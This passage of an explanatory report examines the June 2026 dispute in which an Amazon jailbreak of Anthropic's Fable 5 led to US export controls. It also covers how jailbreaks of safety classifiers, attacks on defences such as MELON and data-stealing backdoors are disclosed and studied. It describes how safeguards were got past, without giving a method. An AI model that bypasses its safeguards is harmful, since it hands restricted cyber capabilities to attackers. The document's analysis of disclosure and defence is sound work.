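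The decision probably helped defenders more than attackers. The companies at immediate risk had six weeks' notice, and the recommended defence doesn't depend on the secret parts of the method. But the advantage is temporary, and it is smallest for developers who received no private warning and lack the staff to monitor their users. UK AISI could reduce that gap by giving vetted developers the full method in confidence, but this would make a leak more likely.

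## Unpublished findings

UK AISI published a paper on its attack on safety classifiers but left out parts of the attack. In June 2026, the US government restricted two Anthropic models because of an unpublished finding. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, an export control order barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. Reporters traced the order to a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found. The researchers' report stayed private throughout the dispute.

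### Three days in June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 has stronger safeguards meant to keep those abilities from the general public.

Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's researchers tested Fable after its launch and that the company promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so the same day and added that the cyber abilities of every frontier model worried him. At least five other companies called senior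 officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Fortune (2026) could not establish whether Amazon had run the tests on its own initiative or at the White House's request.

At 1 p.m. on 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down, a source at the company told Axios. Anthropic did not, and the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

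### What each side claimed

Amazon said very little publicly. A spokesperson said that governments often ask Amazon for advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. After the dispute, Amy Herzog, the security chief of Amazon's cloud division, wrote in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that Amazon's red team had helped to improve Fable's protections, but she did not describe the flaw. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to its models, so it had little obvious reason to want Fable withdrawn.

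The government did not publish its order, but Reuters saw a copy, and iTnews published its account in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made the case publicly on X on 13 June. He wrote that a trusted partner had got past the guardrails between Fable and the abilities of Mythos, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) adds that Sacks rejected Anthropic's description of the flaw as minor because he considered the model behind the guardrails a cyberweapon.

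Anthropic had responded the evening the order arrived, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also said that officials had given it only verbal evidence. A source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve the issue, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved the launch, while an official complained that the company had released the model knowing a jailbreak could happen. Both statements could be true, because Anthropic had said at launch that no safeguard was perfect.

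Anthropic's argument that the flaw was narrow depends on a safety margin in its classifiers, which it deliberately sets to block many requests that are probably harmless. A jailbreak that gets past them may therefore still be far from enabling harm. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable than for any earlier model, and it judged that Amazon's jailbreak fell within it.

Anthropic's argument that the capability was available elsewhere rests on tests it ran after the order. Several weaker models found the same software flaws as Fable. In one case, Fable had also written code to demonstrate how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had not mentioned this code on 12 June. All eight other models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

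Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and seems to have been the only outside expert to read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the test software contained publicly known flaws and others that the researchers had planted. She considered the model's answers ordinary defensive work. Kahn (2026) reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the order, arguing that Anthropic's models were not uniquely good at finding and exploiting flaws. Their experience makes that general claim more credible. But Moussouris says that her colleagues had not read the report, so their letter is weak evidence about the jailbreak itself.

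### What a paper would have supplied

A reviewed security paper would normally have included four things that were mostly missing from the public debate:

| Evidence | What became public |
|---|---|
| Threat model | Lutnick named foreign military intelligence as the danger, but nobody explained which attacks the jailbreak would make easier |
| Success rate | No figure for the original jailbreak |
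| Comparison with other models | Anthropic's summary of its own tests |
| A way to reproduce the result | Press accounts of the technique, but neither Amazon's report nor its test material |

The comparison matters most because Anthropic and the government made claims about different things. Anthropic showed that other models could do what Fable had done in Amazon's report. The government's fear makes more sense if the same jailbreak could also have got Fable to do harder tasks, such as combining several flaws into a complete attack.

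Testers could separate the two possibilities with a fairly simple experiment, for example by giving each model 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. If the jailbroken Fable solved 90 easy and 4 hard tasks, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 solved 88 and 3, the jailbreak would have given attackers almost nothing new. If Fable solved 60 of the hard tasks, Anthropic's tests on the easy ones would be irrelevant. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it published no results of this kind, and outside researchers couldn't run the experiment once the models were offline.

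Coordinated disclosure would have created a record of who knew what and when. Amazon told Anthropic before it told the government, but the order came only days after Fable's launch. By contrast, Google had 90 days to respond to the attack on its API. An agreed deadline and written replies would make it much easier to judge Sacks's claim that Anthropic refused to act.

Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked for much of the missing evidence in a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They requested the technical evaluations and red-team reports behind the order, and the names of those who prepared them. They also asked when the Commerce Department first raised its concerns with Anthropic, whether it had tested other models to the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the restrictions.

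### Why a government might not wait

Peer review takes months, but a criminal can use a jailbreak the day it becomes known. Publishing a working method while Fable was online would have given it to attackers. Officials may also have had intelligence about particular adversaries that they could not reveal. In a real emergency, it would be reasonable to suspend a model before completing the measurements.

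The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out that Anthropic itself had judged the model too dangerous to release without safeguards. If people could easily bypass those safeguards, the danger was foreseeable, and governments intervene over comparable risks from other technologies. Even Zvi, who denies that there was any jailbreak, writes in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that the White House needs the power to have such a model taken offline and deserves some deference when it claims an emergency.

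Officials also had reasons to distrust Anthropic that were unrelated to Amazon's report. The company had given about 50 more organisations access to Mythos than the government had approved, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarise. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said that it quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. The National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. If distrust was the main reason for the order, better evidence about the jailbreak might not have prevented it.

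These reasons justify keeping the method from the public, but they don't explain why officials gave Anthropic so little in writing, since officials could have shared their evidence in confidence. Private export control letters are common in the chip trade, but one this broad had no precedent, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The article urges the Commerce Department to explain the threat publicly, say what would remove it, and state whether other models might face the same restrictions. The government has instead been publishing less. The Center for AI Safety cites reports that earlier in June officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the US government, to stop publishing its evaluations.

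### How access returned

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had dealt with the problem. An official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA considered the company's first changes inadequate (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). Anthropic then made more. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for a list of approved organisations. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back online the next day.

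The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming, though Anthropic does not say how often. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to remove the behaviour would make the model less useful to defenders, and the extra refusals partly support her prediction.

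Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. This is hard to reconcile with the official's account, in which CAISI rejected the first fixes. The researchers may have thought the safeguards were strong and still insisted on closing one gap, but outsiders can't tell without CAISI's results.

Anthropic is drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal has four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others can find it. Scoring the first two would require roughly the experiment that was missing in June. Amazon's jailbreak would score low on both, by Anthropic's account. It would now score high on the fourth because the press has described it. The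 scores will need an independent check, since a developer gains from rating its own flaws as minor.

### Publishing from inside a company

Nicholas Carlini was one of three Anthropic employees due to meet Commerce Department officials on 15 June, according to Axios. He had left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in March 2025. According to Willison's summary in *Career Update*, he left partly because he was frustrated by how difficult it was to publish his research after DeepMind merged with Google Brain. Carlini wrote that AI would need a great deal of safety research soon, more than any one organisation could do, and that "we need to talk about what we're doing".

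Google DeepMind still publishes security research. Its staff helped write the 2025 papers on CaMeL and on backdoors that steal data within an inference batch, and its job advertisement for researchers to work against distillation listed publishing among their duties. But a list of published papers can't show which papers the company delayed or refused to release, or which projects researchers never started because they expected a refusal.

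A company has good reasons to review papers before publication. It may need time to repair a flaw, and it has to protect its customers' data and its own trade secrets. It may also want to hide how a defence works, though secrecy would have done little to protect one called MELON. Nasr and colleagues' attack on MELON worked better when the attacking model knew how the defence worked, but it usually succeeded without that knowledge.

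Internal review does more harm when it favours good news. If a company tests ten defences, finds that eight fail, and approves papers only on the two that work, readers will get a false picture even if every published result is correct. Other developers may then waste months on the eight that failed. A fixed delay for repairs, instead of an open-ended right to refuse publication, would avoid much of this, because researchers would know that they could eventually publish embarrassing results.

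### Protection for outside researchers

Outside researchers don't need an employer's permission to publish, but they have less protection if the developer objects. Bug bounties give them an official channel for reporting flaws. When Fable returned, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne for cyber jailbreaks and promised round-the-clock monitoring of its main reporting channels. Its announcement doesn't specify a reward or any legal terms. A bounty can restrict what participants may publish, so researchers who want to write a paper need to read the rules before submitting.

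A safe harbour is a developer's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow certain rules. For work on AI models, it should also protect their accounts from bans. UK AISI's test accounts were exempt from bans when it attacked Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers. A developer that wants independent testing could offer similar exemptions to vetted researchers, though this would favour those with well-known employers.

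The law only partly protects researchers. The main American anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, allows prosecutions and private lawsuits over unauthorised access to computers. In 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. Publishing may be safer than testing, because American courts have sometimes treated published code as protected speech. Herrera and Nolan report that the same principle could support a challenge to the order against Anthropic.

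Export controls are a further risk for researchers who work across borders. In 2013, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on such controls, added rules on "intrusion software" that were broad enough to cover vulnerability disclosure and emergency responses to attacks. Moussouris helped to renegotiate the agreement, and it took years to win exemptions for defensive work. The Fable order had a similar side effect, because it barred all foreign researchers from testing the model, even to check whether the government was right.
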